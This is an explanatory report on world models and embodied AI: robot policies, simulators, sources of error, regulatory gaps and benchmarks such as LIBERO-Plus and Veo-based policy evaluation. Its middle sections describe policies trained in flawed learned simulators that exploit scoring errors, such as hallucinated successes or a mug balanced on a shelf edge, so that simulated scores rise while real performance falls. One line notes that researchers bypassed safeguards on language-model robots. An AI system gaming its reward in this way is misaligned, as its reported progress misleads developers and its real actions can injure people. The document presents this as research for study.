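# Robots, world models and the gaps in AI risk frameworks

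## What are world models and embodied AI systems?

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, usually in response to an action. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. The two only partly overlap, since many warehouse robots run without a world model, and a world model that forecasts how a wildfire will spread may never control a machine. But developers increasingly use world models to train, test and control embodied systems, and an error in either can injure someone. Many of the people who drafted today's AI rules were thinking of chatbots and image generators.

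In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions in it before they act. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this idea from there through control theory and classical robot planning to its recent revival, which they credit to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and large video generators. For decades engineers wrote the rules of world models by hand, but current models learn them from video, sensor logs and records of machines' actions and their results.

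### Predicting the next state

The core of a world model is one conditional probability:

p(next state | state, action)

This gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "State" means everything about the scene that matters for the task, such as where the cup is, how full it is, and how fast the gripper is moving. Machines can't access the state directly. They only have observations, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and many models predict the next observation instead. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses y for the target in both cases. The model draws y at time t+1 from a learned distribution conditioned on the observation and action at time t. To predict further ahead, the software feeds the predicted state back in with another action and repeats the process. The resulting chain of predictions is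 called a rollout.

A language model has a similar formula, p(next word | words so far), but it has no separate term for an action. The action term in a world model lets an engineer hold the state fixed, swap one action for another and compare the two predicted futures. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, call this counterfactual reasoning and treat it as a central goal of the field, though they consider the ability to generate coherent environments that respond to action to be at an early stage. The distinction between the two kinds of model is not perfectly sharp, because a user can describe an action to a chatbot and ask what would follow. But the chatbot still predicts text, and its training objective does not tie that text to where the cup ends up.

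### One household task, step by step

One of Zhang, Zeng and Zhang's examples is a robot that clears a table. Suppose its instruction is to put the dishes in the sink, and a half-full glass stands in front of the plate it should pick up first.

The robot's cameras capture an image with depth, its joint sensors measure the arm's position, and software combines these into an estimate of the state. A planning program then proposes several movements: reach over the glass, reach around it, or move it out of the way. The world model predicts what would happen in the first second or two of each movement. In some of the predictions for reaching over, the elbow clips the glass. A scoring function rewards progress towards a clear table and penalises spills, and reaching around the glass scores highest. The controller converts that choice into motor commands, but the robot carries out only the first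 fraction of the movement before the cameras take a new image and the loop starts again.

Engineers call this arrangement model-predictive control. The repetition matters because the glass is never exactly where the model predicted. Frequent checks correct small errors, but they can't save a glass that is already falling.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

The term "world model" is now used loosely. The best-known attempt to clarify it is *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026), by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which sorts systems by what they output. Li has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded World Labs and ran it when the essay appeared. World Labs announced on 28 September 2026 that it is joining the chip maker AMD.

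A renderer generates images for people to look at. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Renderers are the most commercially mature of Li's three types, and their developers optimise them to produce images that look right. An architect can use one to picture a new hospital wing, but the picture is not evidence that the floor would bear its load.

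A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that other software can compute on. A typical example is a digital copy of a warehouse where a robot practises. Conventional simulators, such as the factory models that run on Nvidia's Omniverse platform, are mature but take specialists a long time to build. A learned simulator is a world model used in place of the real world to train or test another system or to inform a decision. It is quicker to make but much less proven. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in reality. A simulator has validity for intended use if it matches reality closely enough for the particular decision that depends on it. For example, the same warehouse model might be good enough for choosing the width of an aisle but useless for predicting whether a gripper will crack an egg.

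A planner outputs actions. Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots need one, and it is the least mature of the types. Li writes that almost all recent robot demonstrations took place in heavily constrained laboratory setups. This is slightly overstated, because in 2025 π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, cleaned homes that were not in its training data. But Li's larger point about reliability still holds, since success in a handful of new kitchens is little evidence of how a robot would perform over a year of daily use.

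Products do not always fit neatly into one category of the taxonomy. Li's June essay describes World Labs' Marble, which turns a prompt into an explorable 3D scene, as a first move into simulation, while the Stanford brief she co-wrote a month later uses it as an example of a renderer. Other researchers also set different limits on what counts as a world model. Hou and colleagues include a video generator only if it captures how the future changes under actions a robot could take, even if the futures it generates look plausible. A statute based on their definition would therefore cover a noticeably different set of systems from one based on the taxonomy.

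### Robots that skip the prediction

Many robots have no explicit world model. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Li would classify it as a planner. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classifies it as primarily a policy, which is the roboticists' term for anything that maps observations to actions.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(A | o), where o combines the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is a short sequence of upcoming movements. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can connect the word "mug" to the object before it controls an arm. They then train it further on robot recordings. Google's RT-2, which introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023, encoded each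 movement as text tokens, the units a language model normally uses for pieces of words. Physical Intelligence's π0, a later design with 3.3 billion parameters, computes a sequence of movements in 73 milliseconds on one desktop graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 steps a second. At the cluttered table, a robot of this kind does not compare possible outcomes before it moves, and anything the network has learned about glasses tipping over is implicit in its weights.

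World-action models combine the two approaches by predicting future observations and movements together. DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, generates a short video of what should happen next alongside the movements meant to bring it about. It runs at about 7 cycles a second and replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each run of movements so that errors do not accumulate. *UniWAM* (2026) puts a reasoning module, a video generator and an action predictor into one architecture, and *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) describes Nvidia's Cosmos 3 in similar terms. According to Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, a world-action model need not contain a separate world model while it is running. Some designs use prediction only as a training aid, so investigators may have no predicted future to examine after an accident.

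A further, very recent approach uses general models of the kind that also answer questions and draft emails. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Google has not published the method, so outsiders cannot yet say how well it works.

### Why action-labelled data is scarce

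All the designs that output movements need action-labelled data, which are recordings that pair what a machine sensed with the command it executed and what happened next. A video of someone washing up shows the plates moving but not how hard the fingers pressed, and it contains no motor commands.

Language models could be trained on text that people had already written. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the equivalent data for robots does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Researchers usually collect it by teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movement of every joint. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset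 then reported came to about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compared token counts and put Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from 21 institutions, at about 1/200,000 of a large language corpus. The two ratios differ by a factor of about two, which is closer than one would expect from such rough conversions.

Goldberg's projection that a general-purpose robot is therefore 100,000 years off at current collection rates is meant to provoke, and he expects such robots much sooner. The projection assumes that collection never speeds up and that robots need as much data as chatbots. Collection has already sped up. The LingBot-VLA model of January 2026 used about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, equivalent to more than two years of continuous operation. Pretraining on video may also reduce the amount of robot data needed. DreamZero's developers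 used about 500 hours of robot data and reported more than twice the average task progress of leading vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks, though they measured this themselves.

Developers fill the rest of the gap with substitutes. Nvidia pretrained one version of its GR00T humanoid model on 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, and an earlier version on some 300,000 trajectories generated by a video model. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but Goldberg calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Because real data is scarce, developers are turning to learned simulators for the tasks that are hardest to simulate.

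The other reliable source of recordings is a fleet of machines already at work, which produces more with every shift. Zhang, Wald and colleagues worry that this gives early deployers a lasting advantage over startups, universities and the public bodies that might want to check their products.

### How many machines, and doing what

China dominates humanoid robot production. Chinese firms shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97 percent of the world total, according to an industry report cited by Tao and Zhang (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa gives the same figure for units produced and reports that more than 100,000 are expected for the full year. Chinese firms shipped 14,400 in all of 2025.

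These figures are uncertain, and "tens of thousands" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that the Chinese maker AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the same six months and held 43.1 percent of the global market. That implies a world total of about 22,500, little more than half the total implied by the industry report. The two counts may define a humanoid differently.

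A shipped robot does not necessarily do a job, and none of these counts measures hours worked or tasks finished. The industry report describes routine deployment at scale, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Global Times quotes an analyst who says the industry relied on demonstration orders and state-backed pilots at first and is now moving into ordinary commercial use. It illustrates the story with an AgiBot machine performing a tea ceremony at a theme park.

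Machines with narrower jobs provide clearer evidence of useful work. Goldberg reported in August 2025 that sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had handled over 100 million packages in four years, dropping one a few times an hour. Waymo was then running robotaxis in several US cities, with remote staff who guided a car when it met something unfamiliar. Both operate within a limited operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, that an automated system is designed for. A humanoid sold as a general helper has no such obvious limits, which makes its safety much harder to establish.

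### Three kinds of rule

An AI risk framework is a law, official guideline or company policy that sets out which AI risks developers or users must assess and reduce. Examples include the EU AI Act and the safety policies that leading AI companies publish for their own models. Whether a framework applies to a model often depends on the model's properties. The AI Act, for instance, classifies a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and one of its measures is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOP).

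Product-safety law applies when someone puts a machine on the market, whatever software it runs. It typically requires a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks before sale that the product meets legal requirements. The law places particular emphasis on safety components, which are parts whose failure would endanger people or property, such as the sensor that stops a robot arm when a child leans in. Vehicles have their own product-safety laws.

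Voluntary technical standards are documents in which engineers agree on how to build and test something. For robots, much of their content concerns functional safety, the discipline of showing that protective functions work when needed. Following these standards is optional unless a law, customer or insurer requires it. Standards can also be mandatory. 24 Chasa reports that China's industry ministry has opened a consultation on a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoids, which would require each robot to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on and to carry a tamper-proof identification number.

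All three kinds of rule could apply to the finished robot. It is harder to say which apply to the learned simulator it trained in, since the simulator may never leave the developer's servers and nobody sells it as a machine. Zhang, Wald and colleagues argue that rules about what a system generates and which actions it may take are not enough for such a simulator, and that someone must also establish whether the simulated environment was valid for the developer's use of it.

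## How does an error in a world model become physical harm?

A wrong prediction can cause physical harm only when a machine acts on it, and many wrong predictions make no difference even then. The table-clearing robot's planner picks the same movement even if the world model gets the colour of the glass wrong. But if the model misjudges the elbow's clearance by two centimetres, the planner may score reaching over the glass higher than reaching around it, and the robot then knocks the glass onto the floor. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of error decision-critical, meaning that it changes at least one safety-relevant relation among the available plans, such as which are feasible, which is safest, or how large the predicted safety margin is.

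In the paper's example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. By the time the obstacle reappears, a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little room to stop. Only the loss of the obstacle's position was an error in the ordinary sense, because the predictor and the planner worked correctly on the bad information they received.

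A faulty world model can cause harm even if it isn't on board the machine, because a policy trained in a learned simulator keeps the biases it picked up there after the developer switches the simulator off.

There is little direct evidence for the whole route from a prediction error to physical harm. Wang and colleagues drew on 163 works and note that few follow a prediction all the way to its consequence. Most experiments stop at a worse forecast or a failed laboratory task, so they support one or two steps, and the rest has to be inferred.

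### Convincing pictures of impossible events

A renderer's output only has to look right. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) points out that a video generator can achieve this without representing gravity as constant acceleration or solid objects as impenetrable. It only needs to produce motion statistically similar to the motion in its training data. This motion is usually correct, because dropped objects fall in most videos. But according to the survey *World Models* (2026), current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics and do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

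The errors are concentrated in the events that matter most to a robot that handles objects. *Physion-Eval* (2026) reports that generated video depicts sunsets and static objects well but is much worse at collisions, deformation and anything irreversible. In one of its examples, a plate hits the floor and stays intact. This error would matter little in a film, but *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that developers also use generated video as demonstrations for training robots. A robot trained on the plate clip would learn that plates don't break when dropped.

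A human reviewer would probably catch the unbreakable plate, but would be less likely to notice if the model left out friction, motor limits or worn joints, which barely show on screen. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists all three among the things a learned model may omit. Automated reviewers are not much help yet, since *Principia* (2026) found that most vision-language models were near chance at telling physically consistent clips from inconsistent ones.

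The type of error also varies with the model's design. Zhang and colleagues explain in the Stanford policy brief that video generators with no persistent record of the scene can lose track of objects over time. When Genie 3 was released in 2025, its worlds stayed coherent for only a few minutes. Systems built on explicit 3D geometry keep objects in place better but can still fail to capture how those objects change. A buyer may therefore learn little about one design from a check that suits another.

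*The Invisible Hand of Physics* also found that video models' internal states contain a readable signal of physical plausibility, even when their output breaks the relevant physical law. Developers may eventually be able to use that signal to filter or correct the output, but this would not help a robot already trained on uncorrected output.

### What the simulator leaves out

Even a simulator that produces no images can be misleading. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands that grasp by force, describes several sources of the gap between its simulation and reality. The simulation gave the policy the exact position of every object, while the real robot had to estimate it from imperfect cameras in changing light. Simulated motors were simpler than real ones, so the same command produced a different force on the hardware. Simulated objects were mostly rigid, with simplified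 surfaces, and lacked realistic stiffness and friction.

*Physical AI* (2026) describes another gap that is easier to overlook, in the rule a simulator uses to count successes. Suppose the rule counts a mug as shelved once its base touches the shelf. A mug balanced on the edge then gets the full score, so the robot has no incentive to push it further in.

These gaps widen once the machine is moving. A gripper that overshoots slightly ends up in a position that its training covered less well, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors can compound. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it favours whatever scores well. If a simulator wrongly rewards some strange grip, training tends to find that grip and reinforce it, so the policy can learn to repeat an error that random testing would almost never hit. *WoVR* (2026) describes this problem in learned simulators,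 and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. As a policy's score improves, the policy may therefore drift further from the states where anyone checked the score.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports several versions of this on a real robot arm. The researchers trained video world models to predict what happens when the arm handles bowls, blocks and towels. The most common error in models trained on human demonstrations was "hallucinated success", in which the predicted gripper picks up an object that the real one misses. This happens because people who demonstrate a task mostly succeed at it, so the recordings contain few failures to learn from. A policy then trained inside the demonstration-based model learned to exploit the missing failures,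 and its success rate on the real arm fell.

The same experiments also give reasons not to overstate the danger. The same method raised real-world success by up to 65 percent when the world model was trained on 30 hours of the robot's own unsupervised play, including many fumbles. Some policies that exploited false predictions still worked well on the real arm, possibly because the imaginary situations they had adapted to never came up. But Yin and colleagues also found that prolonged training could keep raising the score in the simulator while real performance got worse, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

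### One simulator for training and testing

In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), co-author Amy Zegart describes a self-driving car that learns to drive in a simulated city and then takes its safety test in the same city. The simulator understates how slippery wet roads are, so the car could pass the test and still crash on a real wet road.

Ignoring reaction time, a car's braking distance is

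d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². Suppose the simulator uses a friction of 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, on every road, and that the true value in the rain is 0.4. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

| | In the simulator (μ = 0.7) | On the wet road (μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance from 20 m/s | 29 m | 51 m |
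| Speed after 29 m of braking | 0 | about 13 m/s |
| Highest speed that allows a stop within 30 m | 20 m/s | 15 m/s |

During training, the car earns points for progress and loses them for collisions. When heavy rain limits its view to 30 metres, it learns to drive at 20 m/s, because in the simulator it can always stop from that speed in 29 metres. For the safety test, the developer places a stalled lorry 30 metres ahead. The simulator computes the braking distance with the same friction of 0.7, so the car stops a metre short of the lorry and passes the test.

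On the real road, the car hits the lorry. At 29 metres, where the simulated car had stopped, the real one is still travelling at about 13 m/s, or 47 km/h. Its remaining speed is v√(1 − 0.4/0.7), because braking has removed only 57 percent of its kinetic energy.

The test could not have caught this because it checks whether the car's driving suits a friction of 0.7, which the car had already been trained for. Adding more test scenes, changing the traffic or making the rain look heavier would not help, since the friction would still be 0.7. Varying the friction would expose the problem if the range reached down to about 0.4. A single hard stop on a wet test track would also expose it, because putting a measured distance of 51 metres back into the formula gives a friction of 0.4.

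A second simulator would help only if it did not share the first one's mistake. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a simulated evaluation is useful evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. Two simulators from different companies can fail this condition if both learned from the same dry-weather recordings.

Companies already use learned simulators for both jobs. Waymo (2026) announced a world model, adapted from Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data for scenes such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo says the model prepares its driving software for rare events and also creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". This does not mean Waymo has made the mistake in the example. It had already driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads, so it has a lot of real driving to check a simulator against.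 But the announcement includes no measurements of how closely the simulated roads match real ones, and a newer company would have far fewer miles to check against.

### Leaving the operational design domain

A friction value of 0.7 is reasonable for a dry road. The simulator in the example would be fine for a taxi service that stops running when it rains, but it becomes dangerous if someone extends the service to wet days without checking the simulator again. A sound model can therefore cause harm with no change to its code if conditions change or its owner moves it somewhere new.

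Models don't reliably flag unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues describe models that produce narrow, confident forecasts for conditions on which they had little data. Planning makes this worse because a planner chooses whichever option has the best predicted outcome, so it picks over-optimistic forecasts more often than over-pessimistic ones. A model whose confidence is accurate on average can therefore still be overconfident about the plans that the machine carries out.

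Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after it found that its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). On 20 April 2026, one car had entered a flooded lane in San Antonio with nobody inside, and the incident caused no injuries. International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* adds that the software had recognised the hazard but still did not keep the car out of the water.

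The software had a defect in conditions where Waymo was willing to operate, so this is not a clean case of a sound system outside its domain. It is relevant because Waymo's interim remedy was to shrink the operational design domain to fit the software. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps while engineers worked on a full repair. Neither news report connects the defect to the learned simulator. Still, Waymo could generate flooded streets on demand in February, and one of its cars drove into a real one in April, which suggests that being able to simulate a hazard does not ensure that the cars can handle it.

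### Old, missing and mistimed sensor data

A world model makes its predictions from sensor data. If a camera frame arrives 200 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 20 m/s has moved four metres since the frame was captured. The model may then forecast the next two seconds perfectly, but from a starting point that is four metres out of date. Combining sensors can add to the error, because a current camera image and an old lidar scan may each be accurate for the moment when it was captured but show the same pedestrian in different places.

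Stored information also becomes outdated. A map may still show a road as open after workers have closed it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. In principle, a car could do that because a camera missed the sign, because an old map outweighed the new image, or because the planner had information about the closure but gave it too little weight. Each fault needs a different repair, and Wang and colleagues warn that the outcome alone cannot establish which part failed first.

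An attacker can also corrupt sensor data, and the bad data then takes the same path through prediction and planning. For accidental faults, the research Wang and colleagues cite shows that late or missing observations affect how well a controller can act, but it does not show how often mistimed sensors injure anyone.

### Harmless sentences, dangerous movements

"Pass me the knife" is an ordinary request in a kitchen, so a text filter has no reason to block it, and a chatbot could discuss it without hurting anyone. When a robot carries out the request, the danger depends on details the words leave out: which way the blade points, how fast the arm moves and where the other person's hand is.

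Better prediction would not necessarily help here. Wang and colleagues distinguish a wrong forecast from a specification error, in which a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint that the planner uses to judge its options. The world model might correctly predict that the blade will pass three centimetres from someone's wrist. If the scoring function counts only speed and a successful handover, the planner will choose that movement whenever it is the quickest, so someone has to add a rule about how close the blade can come to a person.

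A chatbot that is unsure can decline to answer with little loss to the user, but a robot that stops halfway through handing someone a knife is still holding it near them. A two-legged robot may fall if someone cuts its power. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also documents cases in which researchers bypassed the safeguards on robots driven by language models.

### Is the simulated world a new thing to govern?

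Because of failures like these, Zhang and colleagues want someone to check whether a simulated environment is valid for its use. They say governance of foundation models (large, broadly trained models such as those behind chatbots) has mostly concerned content, while governance of AI agents has concerned authority, meaning whether an agent may act and who oversees it. They want governance to cover validity too.

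In the example of the car in the rain, a content reviewer could watch hours of the simulated city and find nothing illegal, offensive or even unrealistic. A permissions reviewer could confirm that the car is allowed to use that road and to brake without asking a human. Both reviews would be correct, and the car would still hit the lorry. Zhang and colleagues call a world model's error "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong", and they stress that it spreads. If ten carmakers trained their software in the same flawed city, all their fleets would brake too late.

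Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both build world models. The funding is a weak reason to discount the brief, because it argues for closer scrutiny of those companies' products. However, the brief also calls a rigid set of rules premature, which would suit any developer.

A sceptical engineer would object, with good reason, that none of this is new. Engineers have always had to show that a simulator matches reality before relying on it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) catalogues wrong physical parameters and crude contact models in robot simulation, and warns that policies can learn to exploit inaccurate dynamics. The braking example would also end the same way if a programmer had typed 0.7 into a conventional simulator by hand. On its own, the brief's best-known example does not show that learned simulators need separate treatment.

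Learning from data changes how anyone would find the error. According to Wang and colleagues, a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about when it is valid, while a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how far they generalise. In the conventional program, the friction value is a line of code that a reviewer can read and question. A learned simulator may have no such line. Friction is implicit in the weights, and its effective value could differ between two equally wet streets because one looks more like the training videos. Checking the value on the first street would not show whether it is right on the second.

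The mistakes may also be biased towards underestimating danger. Yin and colleagues' demonstration data contained too few failures, and recordings of competent human driving have a similar bias, because good drivers rarely skid. A model trained on few skids is more likely to predict too few than too many. The mistakes are also harder to fix in isolation than those in a conventional program. An engineer can correct one friction value in such a program and leave the rest of the code alone, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended, so earlier checks may no longer apply.

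Learned simulators can represent cloth and liquids that conventional ones handle poorly, and for those tasks a hand-written model may be the riskier choice. The sceptic is right that the duty to validate simulators is old. Zhang and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that the usual way of meeting that duty, by examining a simulator's stated assumptions, no longer works for learned ones. A regulator can ask the developer of a conventional simulator what friction it uses on wet roads, but the developer of a learned one would have to brake a simulated car and measure it.

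## Do today's tests predict how these systems behave in the real world?

Today's tests only partly predict how these systems behave in the real world. They can often show which of two robot policies is better, and they are good at exposing weaknesses, but none can yet reliably estimate how often a robot will fail in a real setting such as a home kitchen.

Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Some check whether generated video obeys physics, and others check whether a robot policy still works after someone moves the camera. A few studies run the same policy in a learned simulator and on a real robot, then compare the scores. Safety benchmarks check whether a model detects danger.

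### Measuring the physics in generated video

Early video benchmarks such as VBench scored a clip's visual quality, smoothness and match to its prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not score its physics. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench, both from 2024, test physical common sense instead, and WorldModelBench, from 2025, evaluates video generators as world models.

WorldModelBench has 350 test cases and a maximum score of 10. A system can earn up to three points for following the instruction, two for visual common sense, and five for avoiding five kinds of physical error: breaking Newton's laws, creating or destroying mass, implausible fluids, solid objects that pass through each other, and wrong gravity. The leading systems score at or near the maximum for physics. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists physics scores of 4.80 for Google's Veo 3, 4.84 for OpenAI's Sora 2 and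 5.00 for Kling. It also lists 5.00 for Qwen-RobotWorld, whose developers wrote the report.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) suggests that video generators have not mastered physics, despite the results in that table. Its 40 controlled tasks cover mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and phase changes, electromagnetism and surface tension. The scoring software first checks that the relevant quantity is visible in the clip and then measures it. In a test of eight video generators and 1,280 videos, the best generator scored 57.76 out of 100, and results varied widely between tasks.

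The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Suppose a generated video shows a ball falling at constant speed. A judge looking for gravity errors may see the ball going down and find nothing wrong. But a real ball dropped from rest accelerates, covering distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in successive equal intervals, while anyone who measured the clip would find 1 : 1 : 1. A robot trying to catch the ball needs those distances to be right.

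Kling's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because Kling scored lowest of the five general video generators in the table at following instructions (1.59 out of 3). A clip that leaves out the requested event has fewer chances for physics errors.

Judging physical realism is itself difficult. *PhyGround* (2026) reports that human reviewers get tired and have response biases, while automated reviewers lack enough knowledge of physics or are hard to audit. It splits "physical realism" into 13 laws, each with sub-questions about things a viewer can observe, and trains a specialised judge model on the human answers. Separate scores are useful to a buyer. For example, only a generator that handles collisions well would be useful for training a robot arm, but it could have the same average score as one that handles shadows well and collisions badly.

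The measurement approach is the more convincing of the two, though *Last Exam* validated its measurements on synthetic videos with known physics, which are tidier than a real generator's output. Its score also doesn't measure safety. A model can lose points for getting surface tension wrong and still be adequate for a forklift, or score well overall but misjudge the contact that makes a gripper drop a glass. WorldArena comes closer to what a robot developer needs. According to Zhang and colleagues, it evaluates how useful a world model is for training, testing and planning robot behaviour, as well as how good its output looks.

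### Near-perfect scores until the camera moves

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark for robot policies. A simulated arm receives an instruction, such as to put a bowl on a plate, and the benchmark records whether it succeeds. The simulator is conventional, with hand-written physics. Good policies now complete nearly all of the standard tasks, so the scores no longer separate them well.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven test conditions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes reduced some success rates from 95 percent to below 30. Changes to camera viewpoint and starting position had the largest effect.

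Newer policies do better but have the same weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of the model ABot-M0 that completed 96.75 percent of the standard LIBERO tasks. With no further training, it completed 80.03 percent of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports results for MCF-Proto, a different model designed partly to cope with changes of viewpoint.

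| What changed | ABot-M0, success | MCF-Proto, success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 60.8% | 66.0% |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Background | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 98.3% |

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation for the first two rows. Many policies output movements in fixed coordinates, so "reach for the mug" requires different numbers when the arm starts somewhere else, and the policy has to work them out from an angle it has never seen. MCF-Proto describes movements relative to a local frame that it picks from the current observation, so the numbers change less. A darker room or a patterned tablecloth doesn't change the geometry, so it reduces performance less.

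An average score can hide a much worse result under one condition. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy, w²VLA, that separates interpreting the instruction from moving the arm. Rewording the instruction did not lower its score, and with noisy sensors it scored 88.1 percent, the best of the models compared. When the camera moved, it scored 9.8 percent. That might be acceptable in a factory with a fixed camera, but a home robot's viewpoint changes whenever it turns its head.

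The results on wording are the hardest to interpret. Fei and colleagues found that rewording instructions made little difference to most models, but also that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. A robot that ignores its instruction will perform the same however it is phrased. Rewording did affect some models in the 2026 comparison: π0.5 lost 10.4 points, and two versions of a policy called OTTER lost more than 56. Such losses may occur partly because the models are using the words. A fairer test would change the task in the instruction and check that the robot does something different.

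*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each disturbance at three levels of severity. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, shifting the camera reduced success from 63 percent at the mildest level to 46 and then 29 percent. Noise in the position of the gripper was worse, with scores of 59.5, 33.5 and 16.5 percent. Typing errors in the instruction lowered success from 61 to 42.5 percent, while paraphrases had almost no effect. When distracting objects were added, success rose from 72 to 81.5 percent as the supposed severity increased. A test that its designer considers harder is evidently not always harder for the robot, so a developer can't assume that a policy which passes a severe test would also pass a mild one.

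All these results come from a simulator, so they are limited evidence about real robots. They also count only success or failure. A robot that leaves the bowl where it was gets the same zero as one that sweeps it onto the floor, even though only the second causes damage. Still, the low scores are more informative than the high ones, because a policy that can't cope with a moved camera in a clean simulation is unlikely to cope with one in a real kitchen.

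### The same policy in a simulator and on a real robot

Google DeepMind has made the comparison directly. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) turned the video generator Veo 2 into a learned simulator of a two-armed robot. They trained it further on robot recordings so that, given the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions, it could generate what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy under test uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or failure.

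The team ran eight versions of a Gemini vision-language-action model through 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks such as moving grapes into a particular compartment of a box. Some instructions had typos, and others were in a different language. The team then ran the same combinations on real robots. The study included more than 1,600 real-world trials.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. However, the real robots succeeded more often than the simulator predicted.

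Choromanski and colleagues also tested the policies in conditions they had not met in training. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting image, and recreated each scene on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real robot showed the same general pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. In the videos, many of the failures seemed to occur because the robot favoured familiar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a more familiar banana.

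The most interesting part for safety is a search for dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes with a hazard, such as a person's hand near a red block, and gave the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" In the simulation, the gripper touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. Testing this first on a real person would have been reckless, so a simulator that finds such cases is valuable even if it is often wrong about other things. However, these are selected examples, and they don't show how many real hazards the simulator would miss.

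The study has other limits. The simulator struggled with small objects and close contact, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Eight seconds of simulation is enough to pick up a banana but not to clear a table, and the team says consistent generation for a minute or more has yet to be achieved. Google also built the policies and the simulator and chose the scenes. The real trials would expose a mistake shared by the policies and the simulator, but only in the conditions the team chose to recreate.

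### Right order, wrong failure rate

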